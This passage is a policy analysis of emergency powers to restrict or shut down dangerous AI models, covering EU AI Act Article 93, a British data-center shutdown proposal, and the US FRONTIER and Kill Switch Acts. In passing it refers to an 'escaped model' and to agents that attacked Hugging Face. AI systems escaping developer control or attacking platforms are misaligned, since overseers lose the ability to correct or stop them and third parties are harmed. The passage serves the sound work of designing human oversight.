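Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a company restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any resulting promises binding.

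Article 93 is more like a regulator's ordinary enforcement power than an emergency power. It does not specify an event that must happen before the Commission can act, and it does not limit how long a restriction lasts. It suits a danger that develops over months. The Commission's option to hold discussions before acting would be a weakness if a model were spreading within hours, though the Commission does not have to use it.

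The EU's AI Act is more flexible about which models count. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are equivalent. The Act could therefore cover the escaped model of 4 × 10²⁵ operations under its plain wording. But it mainly concerns models on the European market and generally excludes testing and development before release there. It would probably have been no more useful than the Kill Switch Act against the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

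A proposed British amendment would let the government shut down data centers. This power wouldn't need a compute threshold or a revenue test, and it could reach a model running on rented machines after its developer had lost control of it. But one data center can serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with AI, so shutting it down to stop a dangerous model could also cut off a hospital's records. Backup power, which Colgan and colleagues warned about, could also keep a data center running after the electricity company was ordered to cut it off. Shutdown is best kept as a last resort for when the developer can't or won't stop the model.

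### What the critics object to

Most of the published argument about the FRONTIER Act concerns its effect on state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes this restriction on states in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than the federal government.

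The sponsors replied that developers need one set of rules. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters said he preferred uniform standards to fifty different ones. In November, Trahan conceded this point. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her revised summary said the bill would override only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place, though she had not yet released the full text.

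The advocacy group ARI also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no protected way to report violations. This matters for the emergency power because the Secretary can't make a finding about a danger he hasn't heard of, and when a company uses a model only internally, its employees may be the only people who know of the danger. An engineer who expects to lose her job for reporting it may wait until she is certain, and by then it may be too late for a provisional order. Of the changes critics have asked for, protecting whistleblowers would probably do the most to make section 8 work.

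Another objection is that the bill covers too few companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, praises the bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) for concentrating on the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. That is a fair reason to limit the audits, which are expensive, but a weaker reason to limit an emergency power, which places no burden on a small company unless its model becomes dangerous.

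Section 8 has attracted much less argument than the clause on state laws. In Switzerland in 2013, the public similarly debated vaccination and hardly discussed the closures that the government later ordered. If Congress passed the bill after a long fight over state laws, members would have debated it at length but might have given little thought to whether a secretary should be able to suspend a model for 45 days without a judge.

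### Whether either bill will pass

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that it was "a common sense idea" and that Congress could pass it before the new members arrived in January. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte because he had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say her changes would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help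 build their successors, and protect stronger state laws. None of the reported changes concerns the time limits or the courts.

Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties, but the timing of any law is uncertain.

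The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll is good evidence that the public wants Congress to do something about AI, but it doesn't show what voters think about waiting for an incident or letting a secretary act on a foreseeable risk. It also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, so some of the 56 percent may have had no view on frontier models.

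Lieu's timetable also raises a question about consent, because if Congress passed his bill in December, voters would have just replaced many of the members voting for it. Those members would be legally entitled to vote, and a real emergency in January would make the vote look wise. But the Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write its first rules, and the bill's testing exemption still needs fixing. Waiting a few weeks would let the newly elected members debate the power and give the sponsors time to add an end date for orders.
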